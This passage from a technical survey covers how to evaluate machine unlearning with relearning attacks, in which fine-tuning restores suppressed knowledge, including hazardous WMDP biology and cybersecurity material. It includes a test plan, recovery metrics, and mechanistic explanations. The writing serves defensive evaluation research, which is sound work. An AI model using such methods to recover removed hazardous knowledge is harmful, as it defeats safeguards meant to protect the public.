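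A model may pass these checks and still be unable to learn. To test for this, the evaluator can fine-tune the unlearned and original models on new, harmless facts, such as the birth years of invented people, and compare how quickly each learns. Some of the new facts should belong to the forgotten subject, such as biology. If the unlearned model learns birth years easily but struggles with harmless new facts in biology, the unlearning has made biology harder to learn, and the relearning test reveals little about what biology the model still knows.

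| General performance after the attack | New facts | Forgotten facts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not learned | Don't return | Broken model |
| Normal | Not learned | Don't return | Resistance to learning, with knowledge possibly still present |
| Normal | Learned | Don't return | No sign of surviving knowledge in a test of this strength |
| Normal | Learned | Return | Surviving knowledge, if the never-trained model does not improve too |

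### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer has unlearned 900 independent facts and can test each with a four-option question. The evaluator splits them at random into 600 for retraining, 150 for choosing the best run and 150 for the final score. The relearning set contains the 600 facts and 100 invented ones, 50 of which are about the forgotten subject. Each fact appears once as a sentence and once as a question.

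The grid tests LoRA and full fine-tuning at four learning rates each, with each rate about three times the previous one and a higher range for LoRA. With three seeds per combination, each model needs $4\times2\times3=24$ runs, so testing the unlearned, never-trained and original models takes 72. Every run lasts 1,000 updates, with a batch size of 16 and learning-rate warmup, and the evaluator scores the model after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 updates.

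This produces 120 scores for each model. If they were independent, the best of 120 scores from a model that only guesses would average about 34 percent. The evaluator therefore uses the 150 selection questions to pick one run and step for each model, leaving out any run that lowers general performance by more than 10 percent. The model's result is its score at that run and step on the other 150 questions.

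For a model with true accuracy $p$, the standard error on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 150 questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is 3.5 points at 25 percent accuracy and 4.1 points at 50 percent. The difference between two models near chance has a standard error of about 5 points, so the evaluator requires a gap of more than 10 points before reporting that knowledge survived. Running more seeds does not remove the error from having only 150 questions. An unlearned model would have to recover about a fifth of the facts for the test to detect surviving knowledge four times out of five.

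Before the first run, the evaluator writes down when to stop:

- If the best learning rate for any model is at the end of the range, add the next rate for all three models, at most twice for LoRA and twice for full fine-tuning. Each addition takes nine runs, so the total cannot exceed 108.
- If the unlearned model beats the never-trained one by more than 10 points, report surviving knowledge.
- If it doesn't, check that the unlearned model learned at least 90 percent as many of the new facts as the original did. Check also that the original, with the settings chosen for the unlearned model, kept at least 90 percent of its accuracy on the target questions. If either check fails, report the test as inconclusive.
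- Otherwise, report that no recovery above 10 points appeared within 1,000 updates, and list the settings.

The evaluator needs more questions rather than more runs to detect smaller amounts of surviving knowledge. Using 600 final questions instead of 150 reduces the margin from 10 points to 5.

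## Scoring how little data brings the knowledge back

The test plan above fixes the amount of fine-tuning and then measures accuracy. An evaluator can also set a target accuracy and count how much fine-tuning each model needs to reach it. These counts are easy to relate to an attacker's effort, but they don't separate the knowledge in a model from how easily the model learns.

### Relearning time and sample efficiency

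Let $A_M(n)$ be the accuracy of model $M$ on the target set after an amount $n$ of fine-tuning. For a threshold $\tau$, the count is

$$n_M(\tau)=\min\{n : A_M(n)\ge\tau\}$$

If $n$ counts gradient steps, it is the relearning time. If $n$ counts different training examples, it measures relearning sample efficiency, and a smaller count means the knowledge comes back more easily.

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearning time as the number of epochs (passes through the forget set) that the unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy. Some earlier studies measured it in seconds. The time in seconds depends on the hardware, and the length of an epoch depends on the size of the forget set, so training steps are easier to compare if the batch size is the same.

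The evaluator then divides the unlearned model's count by the never-trained model's. With $U$ for the unlearned model and $N$ for the never-trained one, the ratio and the savings are

$$\rho=\frac{n_U(\tau)}{n_N(\tau)},\qquad S=1-\rho$$

This is Ebbinghaus's formula, with the never-trained model's effort replacing the effort of the first learning. In the following made-up example, the never-trained model needs 2,000 examples to reach the threshold.

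| Unlearned model | Examples needed | Ratio | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| B | 1,500 | 0.75 | 25% |
| C | 4,000 | 2 | −100% |

Model A almost certainly kept much of the knowledge. Model B may have kept a little, or its examples may have come in a lucky order.

No model can know less about a set of facts than one that never saw them, so the extra 2,000 examples that make Model C look like the best result must have another cause. The unlearning may have damaged the model's general ability to learn, or taught it to avoid certain answers, a habit that fine-tuning first has to undo. C could even have kept as much knowledge as A, if the damage made relearning take 80 times as many examples.

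The control adapted from Nelson's, which uses new facts of equal difficulty, helps to separate these explanations. Suppose C needs 16,000 examples to reach the same accuracy on new facts. It then needs only a quarter as many for the forgotten facts, and this savings of 75 percent is good evidence of memory. If C needs 4,000 examples for both, it shows no sign of memory and learns at half the speed of the never-trained model.

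### The anamnesis index

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, turned this ratio into a standard score for image classifiers. They had noticed that some unlearned models regain much of their accuracy within a few steps but then take very long to reach the original level. Their anamnesis index therefore counts the mini-batches that a model needs to come within a margin of $\alpha$ percent of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes:

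$$\text{AIN}=\frac{rt(M_u,M_{\text{orig}},\alpha)}{rt(M_s,M_{\text{orig}},\alpha)}$$

Here $rt$ is the count, $M_u$ is the unlearned model and $M_s$ is a model trained from scratch without the forgotten classes. The index runs from zero to infinity, and the best value is 1. A value far below 1 means that information about the forgotten classes remains. Chundawat and colleagues also treat a value far above 1 as a warning, because unlearning may have changed the weights enough for somebody to detect it.

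They suggest a margin of 5 to 10 percent and used 5 percent in their experiments. If the margin is very wide, every model reaches the target quickly and the index is always near 1. A very narrow margin makes the result unstable.

One of their methods, gated knowledge transfer, trains a new network to imitate the original on artificial images. It discards any image that the original gives at least a 1 percent probability of belonging to a forgotten class. In a classifier for photographs of house numbers, this method reduced accuracy on one digit to zero, the same as in the retrained model. Despite the equal accuracy, the index was only 0.37, meaning the new network relearned the digit in about a third of the time the retrained model needed.

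In three cases involving two other network designs, the index gave misleadingly high values of 143, 211 and 212. Chundawat and colleagues call these values anomalous and explain that the retrained model had reached the target in a single epoch, which made the denominator very small. The three unlearned models were also badly damaged, and their accuracy on the classes they were supposed to keep had fallen from 83 to 39 percent, from 60 to 41 percent and from 85 to 57 percent. They resemble model C, and their high values are not evidence that they forgot more thoroughly.

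A perfect score can be just as misleading. One classifier had an index of 1 even though a simpler method had left it with 99.4 percent accuracy on the handwritten digit it was meant to forget, down from 99.6 percent. Presumably both this model and the retrained one reached the target by the first measurement, so the ratio was one divided by one. Evaluators should check that the model has forgotten something before they calculate the index, and measure often enough to tell a fast recovery from an immediate one.

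### Relearning convergence delay

Instead of counting the steps to a threshold, Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the model's error during the whole of relearning. If $\Phi(t)$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set, the relearning convergence delay is

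$$\text{RCD}=\int_0^\infty\left[\Phi(t)-\Phi^*\right]dt\;\approx\;\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi(t)-\Phi^*\right]$$

If the error starts at 0.8, its sum over all epochs is 1.6 when it halves each epoch and 8 when it falls by 10% each epoch.

For image classifiers, Tran and Woo measure error as the share of wrong answers and add it up over 100 epochs, so dividing the score by 100 gives roughly the average error during relearning. The table shows one comparison, with each score also divided by the retrained model's score.

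| Model | RCD | Share of the retrained model's RCD |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 44.91 | 1.00 |
| Random labels | 30.82 | 0.69 |
| SCRUB | 8.37 | 0.19 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 4.32 | 0.10 |

The SCRUB model averaged about 8 percent error while relearning, compared with 45 percent for the retrained model. This fits SCRUB's fast recovery in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments.

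Tran and Woo also derive an upper limit for the score. It holds for a convex loss, which has a single valley, and for gradient descent with a suitable step size:

$$\text{RCD}\le\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left(L_u-L^*\right)$$

The bracket is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set minus the lowest possible loss. The fraction is the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss, and a high value makes training slow. A developer can raise both factors without removing any knowledge, the first by making the model's answers worse and the second by making its weights harder to train. Tran and Woo's own unlearning method targets these two factors. It uses gradient ascent and mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step.

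A higher RCD therefore does not always mean better forgetting, although Tran and Woo set out to maximise it. The target should be the retrained model's score, as with the anamnesis index. In Tran and Woo's tests on randomly chosen images, the retrained model nearly always scored highest, so maximising RCD did little harm there.

The score also depends on the training settings. Tran and Woo tried three learning rates between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. When the forget set consisted of whole classes, the scores moved closer together as the rate fell, and at $10^{-6}$ the methods were almost impossible to tell apart. A model that barely learns in 100 epochs keeps nearly all its initial error, regardless of how much knowledge remains after unlearning.

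The choice of optimizer can reverse the result. To slow relearning, Tran and Woo added noise and gradient ascent to two methods for removing nude images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When they relearned the images with Adam, a common optimizer, instead of plain gradient descent, the additions lowered the RCD by 1 to 5 percent. They conclude that all the versions are about equally vulnerable to this attack.

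### Correcting the recovery rate for guessing

Guessing affects both counts and accuracies, but its effect is easiest to see in the recovery rate from Deeb and Roger's test, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the original model's. In another made-up example, the same retraining brings the never-trained model to 31 percent accuracy, the unlearned model to 74 percent and the original model to 80 percent. The plain recovery rate is $74/80$, or 0.93. But the never-trained model, which had no knowledge to recover, would still have a rate of $31/80$, or 0.39.

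Subtracting the never-trained model's accuracy from both parts corrects this:

$$\frac{A_U-A_N}{A_O-A_N}=\frac{74-31}{80-31}\approx0.88$$

The corrected rate is 0 for a model that does no better than the never-trained one and 1 for a model that does as well as the original. The correction matters most when little knowledge has come back. If the unlearned model reached only 40 percent, the plain rate would be 0.5 and the corrected rate 0.18.

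Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate of under 35 percent for random birthdays after unlearning with gradient difference, but little of that may reflect birthdays that survived unlearning. A model without the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly after the same retraining, that accuracy alone would give a recovery rate of about 31 percent.

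Without a never-trained model, an evaluator can subtract the 25 percent accuracy expected from guessing among four options, which gives a corrected rate of 0.89 in the example. This subtraction is too small if retraining also teaches the model a trick, such as choosing the longest option. If that trick raised the never-trained model's accuracy to 46 percent, the corrected rate would be 0.82.

The corrected rate becomes unreliable when the original model is only slightly more accurate than the never-trained one. With 150 questions and independent errors, the standard error in the main example is about 0.09. If the original model reached only 45 percent and the unlearned one 43 percent, the corrected rate would be 0.86 with a standard error of about 0.4. The corrected rate should always be reported with the three accuracies.

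### The dispute over sample efficiency

The best argument for sample efficiency is that it measures how much effort an attack takes. Deeb and Roger prefer a different test, but they consider relearning time and sample efficiency relevant when an attacker with limited computing resources wants to make the model useful again. They also concede that safety may require only making information hard enough to reach, rather than removing it. A participant in the discussion of the progress report *Unlearning needs to be more selective* similarly suggests that making a model unable to relearn harmful tendencies may be too much to ask, and that resistance to attacks requiring less effort is a more realistic aim.

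The protection gained by making an attacker use more examples to restore the knowledge depends on how many suitable examples the attacker can get. Raising the number needed from 50 to 1,500 does little to stop someone who can download thousands of relevant papers, but it may be enough if the only suitable examples are a few dozen leaked records.

Deeb and Roger's main objection is that there is no reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 200 steps or 50 examples, that number doesn't show whether the model had hidden the information or had lost it and learned it again. A model never trained on the information supplies the baseline, where one exists. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used such a model, called the oracle. Its researchers trained two other models to copy the oracle's outputs until they matched almost perfectly, according to a later post about the work, *Bitter Lessons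 from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The model that started from weights already containing the forbidden skill relearned it rapidly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

All three models behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so the experiment is strong evidence that relearning speed can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in a model's outputs. The objection still applies to large commercial models, because the usual substitute is a model trained on filtered data, and the ratio changes with the filter.

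Deeb and Roger also object that an unlearning method can do well on these scores simply by making fine-tuning slower, as with model C. For an evaluator who only wants to know how difficult an attack is, the score should reflect a slowdown, provided that the slowdown survives a change of learning rate or a switch to LoRA. The slowdowns from RepNoise and TAR did not meet this condition.

Deeb and Roger's own test has the same weakness, since it also relies on fine-tuning. In response, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (a post about their study) and the discussion below it argue that lasting resistance to fine-tuning is probably hopeless when an attacker has the weights and decent resources. Even a little effort by the attacker tends to be enough. On this view, both tests work for now because no defence holds for long, and both would fail if a defence did hold.

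A commenter on the same post raises a different problem: fast relearning might occur even after complete removal. If someone could remove every fact about Harry Potter from a model, what remained might still be structured so that teaching it a few of those facts would restore the rest. The reply is that such removal would provide little security. For example, if every fact had been replaced with its opposite, an attacker could recover the originals by reversing the model's answers.

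The reply is convincing when the shape of the hole determines the missing facts, because those facts are then still in the weights by the mutual-information definition. But a hole might also help the model learn new facts about wizards quickly without giving any clue to the old ones. The model would then need few examples, yet it would not answer questions about facts left out of the relearning set. Measuring both savings and recovery of the left-out facts therefore tells the evaluator more than measuring either alone. High scores on both point to surviving knowledge, while high savings without recovery may mean only that the model is well prepared to learn the subject.

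### Threshold, order and compute

Which model looks safer can depend on the threshold. These made-up figures give the accuracy of two unlearned models after separate runs on relearning sets of different sizes. The original model scores 75 percent.

| Examples | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 52% | 26% |
| 100 | 56% | 31% |
| 500 | 58% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 59% | 71% |
| 4,000 | 61% | 73% |

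D needs 10 examples to reach a threshold of 50 percent and 4,000 to reach 60 percent, while E needs 2,000 for either. D has the pattern that led Chundawat and colleagues to add a margin, but a 5 percent margin would not help because D never comes within 5 percent of the original. An evaluator who used only the higher threshold would prefer D, even though ten examples restored more than half of its lost accuracy.

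Chance affects the score most where the accuracy curve is nearly flat. With 150 questions, D's accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily cross 60 percent after 100 examples in one run and only after 4,000 in another. Requiring the model to stay above the threshold at the next dataset size makes an accidental crossing less likely.

Some models never reach the threshold. If the never-trained model is still below it after 10,000 examples, the evaluator can report only that its count is above 10,000. Model A, which needed 50 examples, then has a ratio below 0.005. If the unlearned model also fails to reach the threshold, the ratio is unknown.

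The number of examples needed also depends on which examples are used and in what order, especially when there are few of them. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes model A on five random relearning sequences, and the knowledge returns after 30, 40, 50, 90 and 400 examples. The median is 50 and the mean is 122. An attacker who can try several sequences will need only about 30 examples, so the evaluator should report the range too.

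Relearning from fewer examples doesn't always take less computation. An unlearned model might recover after 40 passes through 50 examples, while the never-trained model needs one pass through 2,000. The unlearned model then needs 97.5 percent less data, but both models process 2,000 examples in total, which takes the same computation if the examples are equally long. An attacker with a handful of leaked documents and a rented graphics card cares about the amount of data, while one with a large library of documents may care more about computation. Reporting the number of different examples, the number of updates and the total number of tokens covers both cases.

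### Reporting the whole curve

All these scores come from the same curve of accuracy against fine-tuning. Relearning time and sample efficiency measure how much fine-tuning it takes to reach a chosen accuracy, and the recovery rate is based on the accuracy after a chosen amount of fine-tuning. RCD measures the area between the curve and the accuracy of a fully trained model.

Recent studies often report how much knowledge returns at only one or a few amounts of fine-tuning data. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small set of paraphrased target facts, then tests it on the original questions. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses 10, 20 and 30 percent of the forget set, which is enough to show a trend. With 20 percent, accuracy rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent, but more knowledge came back as the share increased. In the example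 with models D and E, E would look safer if both were tested only at 500 examples, but D would look safer at 2,000.

The area combines all the points, so curves with different shapes can get the same score. Suppose one model reaches 50 percent accuracy immediately and stays there for 100 epochs, while another answers nothing correctly for 50 epochs and everything correctly for the next 50. Both have an RCD of about 50, but an attacker who can run only five epochs would get half the answers from the first model and none from the second.

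Plotting the curves for the unlearned, never-trained and original models lets readers apply the threshold or budget they care about. Each curve should use the best learning rate for each size of relearning set and show the spread between different draws of examples. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, because on a linear scale up to 4,000 the difference between 10 and 50 examples would be too small to see.

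## Why the knowledge returns and what predicts it

Fine-tuning on one forgotten fact can restore another if unlearning suppressed both through something they share. Researchers disagree about what this shared part is, and have proposed particular weights, directions in a model's activations, and neurons that lower an answer's probability. Each proposal suggests a way to judge from the model's internals how easily knowledge will return, and each has led to a new unlearning method.

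### A toy model with a shared factor

In an illustrative model, the output for fact $i$ is $g\,w_i$, where all facts share the factor $g$ and each has its own factor $w_i$. All factors start at 1, and the correct output for every fact is 1. Unlearning lowers $g$ to 0.1, so every output falls to 0.1.

An attacker then fine-tunes the model on fact $a$ alone, using the squared error $(g w_a-1)^2$. The gradient for $g$ is $2(g w_a-1)\,w_a$, and the gradient for $w_a$ is $2(g w_a-1)\,g$. Since $w_a$ is 1 and $g$ is only 0.1, the first step moves $g$ ten times as far as $w_a$. If the steps are very small, $g^2-w_a^2$ stays constant at $0.01-1=-0.99$. Training stops when $g w_a=1$, which gives $g=0.79$ and $w_a=1.27$. The training did not use fact $b$, so $w_b$ is still 1 and the output for $b$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.79.

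Suppose that unlearning had instead left $g$ at 1 and lowered each $w_i$ to 0.1. The outputs after unlearning would be the same, so no question could distinguish the two models. But fine-tuning on $a$ would mostly change $w_a$, ending at $g=1.27$ and $w_a=0.79$, and the output for $b$ would reach only 0.13. If the attacker fine-tuned on ten facts, the output for $b$ would reach 0.96 in the first model and 0.19 in the second.

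In the linear network with two weights, recovery of $b$ depended on the overlap between the inputs of the two facts. Here the facts share only $g$. Yoon and colleagues' TOFU model had something like a shared factor, since it had mainly lost the opening words common to many answers. Deeb and Roger trained a model to conceal birthdays person by person, and retraining on some of the birthdays still brought back most of the others. Hiding facts separately is evidently harder in a real network than in the toy model.

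### Distance from the original weights

To explain why some of their image classifiers recovered forgotten labels and others did not, Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance $\lVert w_u-w_0\rVert_2$ between the unlearned weights $w_u$ and the original weights $w_0$. SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling, which allowed almost complete recovery, had hardly moved the weights. Two simple methods moved them further and resisted relearning better. Both fine-tune the model on the retain set with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, this fine-tuning did not make the model forget.

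The researchers also tested linear mode connectivity. They mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions,

$$w(t)=(1-t)\,w_0+t\,w_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

and measured the accuracy of each mixture. Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all the way from one to the other. If it collapses in between, a barrier separates them. The original classifier and the never-trained one had a barrier between them, although both had started from the same random weights. There was no barrier between the original and the SCRUB model.

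Siddiqui and colleagues turned these observations into three unlearning methods:

- Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set.
- Weight distance regularization fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning also trains on the retain set, but raises the loss of the model halfway between the original and the current one, to create a barrier.

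The first two methods were much more resistant to relearning than the earlier ones. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a distance of about 66. Connectivity-based fine-tuning was less effective. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but did not move the weights very far, so the researchers consider distance the more reliable predictor. Distance regularization and connectivity-based fine-tuning both made the model considerably more resistant when applied after SCRUB or circuit breaking, while TAR added no resistance.

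The methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new images. The earlier Imagenette result showed that distance regularization did not remove all of the knowledge either.

Rounding the weights of an unlearned language model to fewer bits can also restore forgotten knowledge, perhaps because unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding cancels the changes. In the image classifiers, rounding restored nothing, even where fine-tuning restored nearly everything. Accuracy on the forgotten images hardly changed until the researchers rounded the weights to about 8 bits, when the classifiers stopped working. A model that doesn't recover knowledge after rounding may therefore still recover it after fine-tuning.

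Distance itself is unlikely to cause resistance. If the toy model has 100 facts, lowering $g$ moves the weights by 0.9, while lowering all the separate factors, which is the edit that lasts, moves them by 9. But moving an unrelated weight by 9 would add as much distance and leave the recovery of $b$ at 0.79. Rescaling an attention head, as in the earlier comparison of models with equal outputs, also changes the distance without changing the model's knowledge.

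### Paths between unlearned language models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied connectivity in language models as well as in classifiers. They mostly looked for paths between two unlearned versions of the same original model. They call the property mode connectivity in unlearning (MCU), an abbreviation also used for Xiao and colleagues' minor component unlearning. A path counts as smooth if the loss stays low on the retain set and high on the forget set. The path may be a straight line or a curve whose middle point they find by training.

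Models unlearned with different random seeds often had such a path between them, but models along the same path could differ greatly in other respects. After RMU had made a model forget a collection of news articles, scores for forgetting and retention barely changed along the path, while a measure of privacy leakage, ideally zero, ranged from −100 to +100. Two models with nearby weights and equal accuracy therefore may not protect the forgotten data equally well.

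Cheng and Amiri also tested models whose weights were linearly interpolated between the original model and the unlearned one. For much of the way, these models behaved like the original. Word-for-word reproduction of the forgotten text declined before knowledge of its content did. Stopping unlearning once the model no longer recites a text may therefore leave much of the content in place.

To make a model more resistant to relearning, Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of two unlearned models and three from the path between them. On WMDP's cybersecurity material, the averaged model scored 21.5 percent, compared with 24.1 percent for the ordinary NPO model and 63.7 percent for the original. Both unlearned scores are below the guessing rate, so the difference is weak evidence that averaging removed more knowledge. When fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, however, the averaged model stayed unlearned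 for longer than the ordinary NPO model, which Cheng and Amiri attribute to a smoother loss around the averaged weights.

This is compatible with Siddiqui and colleagues' finding, because they want a barrier between the original and the unlearned model, while Cheng and Amiri want none between the unlearned models they average. Cheng and Amiri did not test whether a barrier to the original model predicts relearning in language models. They found that, on measures of forgetting, most unlearned models had no smooth straight path to the model never trained on the data, with NPO the only exception. Most of the methods therefore probably reached a score similar to that model's through a different mechanism.

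### Which weights the edit changes

*Distance Is Not Enough* argues that distance is misleading whenever an update is random or destructive, because damaging a model also moves it far from its starting point. The paper instead proposes the forget-retain alignment gap, which measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain set.

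In each layer, weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the average strength of that input on forgotten and on retained text. The importance of the weight to each is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $D$ contains the squared change in every weight, the gap is

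$$\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

For example, suppose two weights each have size 1. The first has an input of strength 4 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and the second has the reverse. Changing only the first weight by 1 gives a gap of 0.94. Changing both by 1 moves the weights farther but gives a gap of zero.

Edits to weights whose inputs are inactive on retained text should survive fine-tuning on that text, because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the input $x_j$ as a factor and is therefore zero when $x_j$ is zero. This argument is weaker when the attacker also has examples of the unlearned knowledge, since these activate the inputs again.

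Forget-retain pruning applies the same idea to unlearning. It scores each weight by its importance to the forget set, minus a penalty for importance to the retain set, plus a bonus for size, and ranks the weights in each row by this score. It then zeroes the highest-ranked 3 percent of the weights in the model's feed-forward blocks (MLPs), the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

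The experiments on TOFU measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete when given the beginning. The attacker fine-tuned for one pass on both the forgotten and the retained data. The table gives averages over three sizes of forget set for a model with 1 billion weights. All four unlearned models had nearly the same usefulness score, between 0.49 and 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the never-trained model.

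| Model | Distance | Gap × 100 | Extraction before the attack | Extraction after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.331 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.237 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.099 | 0.201 |
| Never-trained | – | – | 0.064 | 0.071 |

Selective pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons, moved the weights further than forget-retain pruning but allowed more recovery. Without the penalty for harming retained knowledge, forget-retain pruning limited extraction to 0.104 after the attack, but the model's usefulness score was only 0.38 before the attack.

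A control with random noise gives more direct evidence against distance. The researchers added noise to the feed-forward weights of the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared the noised model with the pruned version. They then fine-tuned both on retained data only. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

| Model | Distance | Gap × 100 | Before | After | MMLU before the attack |
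|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| With noise | 404 | 0.39 | 56.2 | 53.5 | 74.0 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 443 | 9.20 | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |

The noisy model recovered no knowledge because it had lost almost none. A predictor based on distance would score it nearly as high as the pruned model. Even the pruned model kept much of its cybersecurity knowledge, and its MMLU score fell by 12 points.

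Across 30 working TOFU models, the gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rise in extraction strength, compared with −0.36 for distance. A perfect predictor of resistance would have a correlation of −1. Without the models made by forget-retain pruning, a method based on the gap, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so the gap's predictive power does not come only from those models.

*Distance Is Not Enough* acknowledges that the gap separates pruning from ordinary unlearning much better than it ranks the ordinary methods. The gap can also rank two methods in the wrong order. In the 3-billion-weight model, selective pruning had a far higher gap than NPO (0.941 versus 0.002) and a far greater distance, but extraction rose more after selective pruning (0.257) than after NPO (0.198). The attacks used a single learning rate, and a stronger attack might change the order.

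The gap takes 25 seconds to compute for the smallest model, while the shortest attack takes about half an hour. A developer can therefore use the gap to discard weak versions early, then run full relearning tests on the rest.

### Dominant and minor directions in the activations

Xiao and colleagues looked at activations rather than weights. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set. The first few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounted for the rest.

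They then measured how much of the change along each direction relearning reversed. With $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ for the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, and $v_k$ for the $k$-th direction, the recovery ratio is

$$\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

A ratio of 1 means relearning has undone all of the change made by unlearning, and 0 means it has undone none. Unlearning had mostly altered the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of these changes, but much less of the change along minor components.

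Xiao and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation of training. If activations vary by $\sigma_k^2$ along direction $k$, then after $T$ steps of relearning the recovery ratio is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. When the first has recovered 90 percent, the second has recovered only 2 percent. After ten times as many steps the second reaches 21 percent, and after a hundred times as many it also reaches 90 percent. By this formula, changes along minor components would delay relearning rather than prevent it. Xiao and colleagues add that the gradients along these directions tend to cancel out between examples, which could stop an attacker from restoring them even with unlimited steps.

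Their method, minor component unlearning, subtracts the average activation's direction and the strongest other directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which steers the changes towards the remaining directions. It can be added to other methods, such as RMU or MLP breaking, which trains the outputs of the feed-forward blocks to stop pointing in their original direction. The researchers also combined it with an existing filter that removes the dominant components from the gradient. The table gives the percentage accuracy on left-out facts after RTT.

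| Unlearning method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| With minor component unlearning | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| With the gradient filter | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| With both | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6, 64.0 and 68.4 percent on the three sets. With both additions, accuracy after the attack was within 7 points of guessing on all three, while the MMLU score fell by less than 1.5 points.

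Minor component unlearning had little effect by itself here, and most of the improvement came from the gradient filter. Combined with RMU, it lowered the score after RTT by 9.4 points on Years but by only 0.7 points on the cybersecurity questions. The filter's success still fits the explanation, because the filter also steers unlearning away from the dominant components.

The gains seem to come from avoiding the dominant directions and not just from restricting the update. The best evidence is an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues used MLP breaking and the filter, and also removed 32 directions from the activations for the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy after RTT was 31.6 percent when they removed the strongest 32 directions, 36.9 percent when they removed the next 32, and 37.6 percent when they removed 32 random ones, about the same as when they removed none. The biology results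 had the same order. The difference on cybersecurity amounts to only about two of the 41 left-out questions, though additions to two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, also reduced the rise in accuracy after RTT.

One result is harder to explain. When the researchers did not treat the average activation as a separate direction, biology accuracy after RTT was 35.4 percent, worse than with the filter alone. They suggest that this average contains information common to all the texts, which relearning restores especially easily. The result may also be partly due to chance, since there were only 29 left-out biology questions.

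### Neurons that suppress the answer

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that unlearning preserves the neurons that store a fact and makes other neurons, which they call spurious unlearning neurons, suppress it. If fine-tuning disrupts the spurious unlearning neurons, the model can use the preserved neurons to produce the answer again.

To find them, Yang and colleagues estimate the influence of each neuron on the probability of the correct answer:

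$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, $x$ the question and $y$ the answer. A neuron with a positive value raises the answer's probability, and one with a negative value lowers it. Erasing a fact should weaken the positive influences, while hiding it should strengthen the negative ones. In the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, most unlearning methods strengthened the negative influences far more than they weakened the positive ones. After unlearning with gradient difference, the suppressing neurons were mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens influence one another.

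This estimate can mislead because the derivative of $P$ is $P$ times the derivative of $\log P$, so all influences tend to shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Weaker positive influence therefore does not prove that a fact is gone. Stronger negative influence is more informative, because it grows despite this shrinkage.

The researchers also translated the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities and checked whether the correct answer was more probable than a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, it was more probable only about 20 percent of the time in layers 18 to 27. A model without the knowledge would be right half the time, so one that is wrong about 80 percent of the time must still contain information about the answer.

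Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference that keeps the negative influences from growing. They tested it with three-option multiple-choice questions about celebrities and fine-tuned the unlearned models on either some of the forgotten facts or 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. The table gives Llama 3.2's percentage accuracy on the remaining forgotten facts.

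| Unlearning method | After 10% of the forgotten facts | After 30% | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

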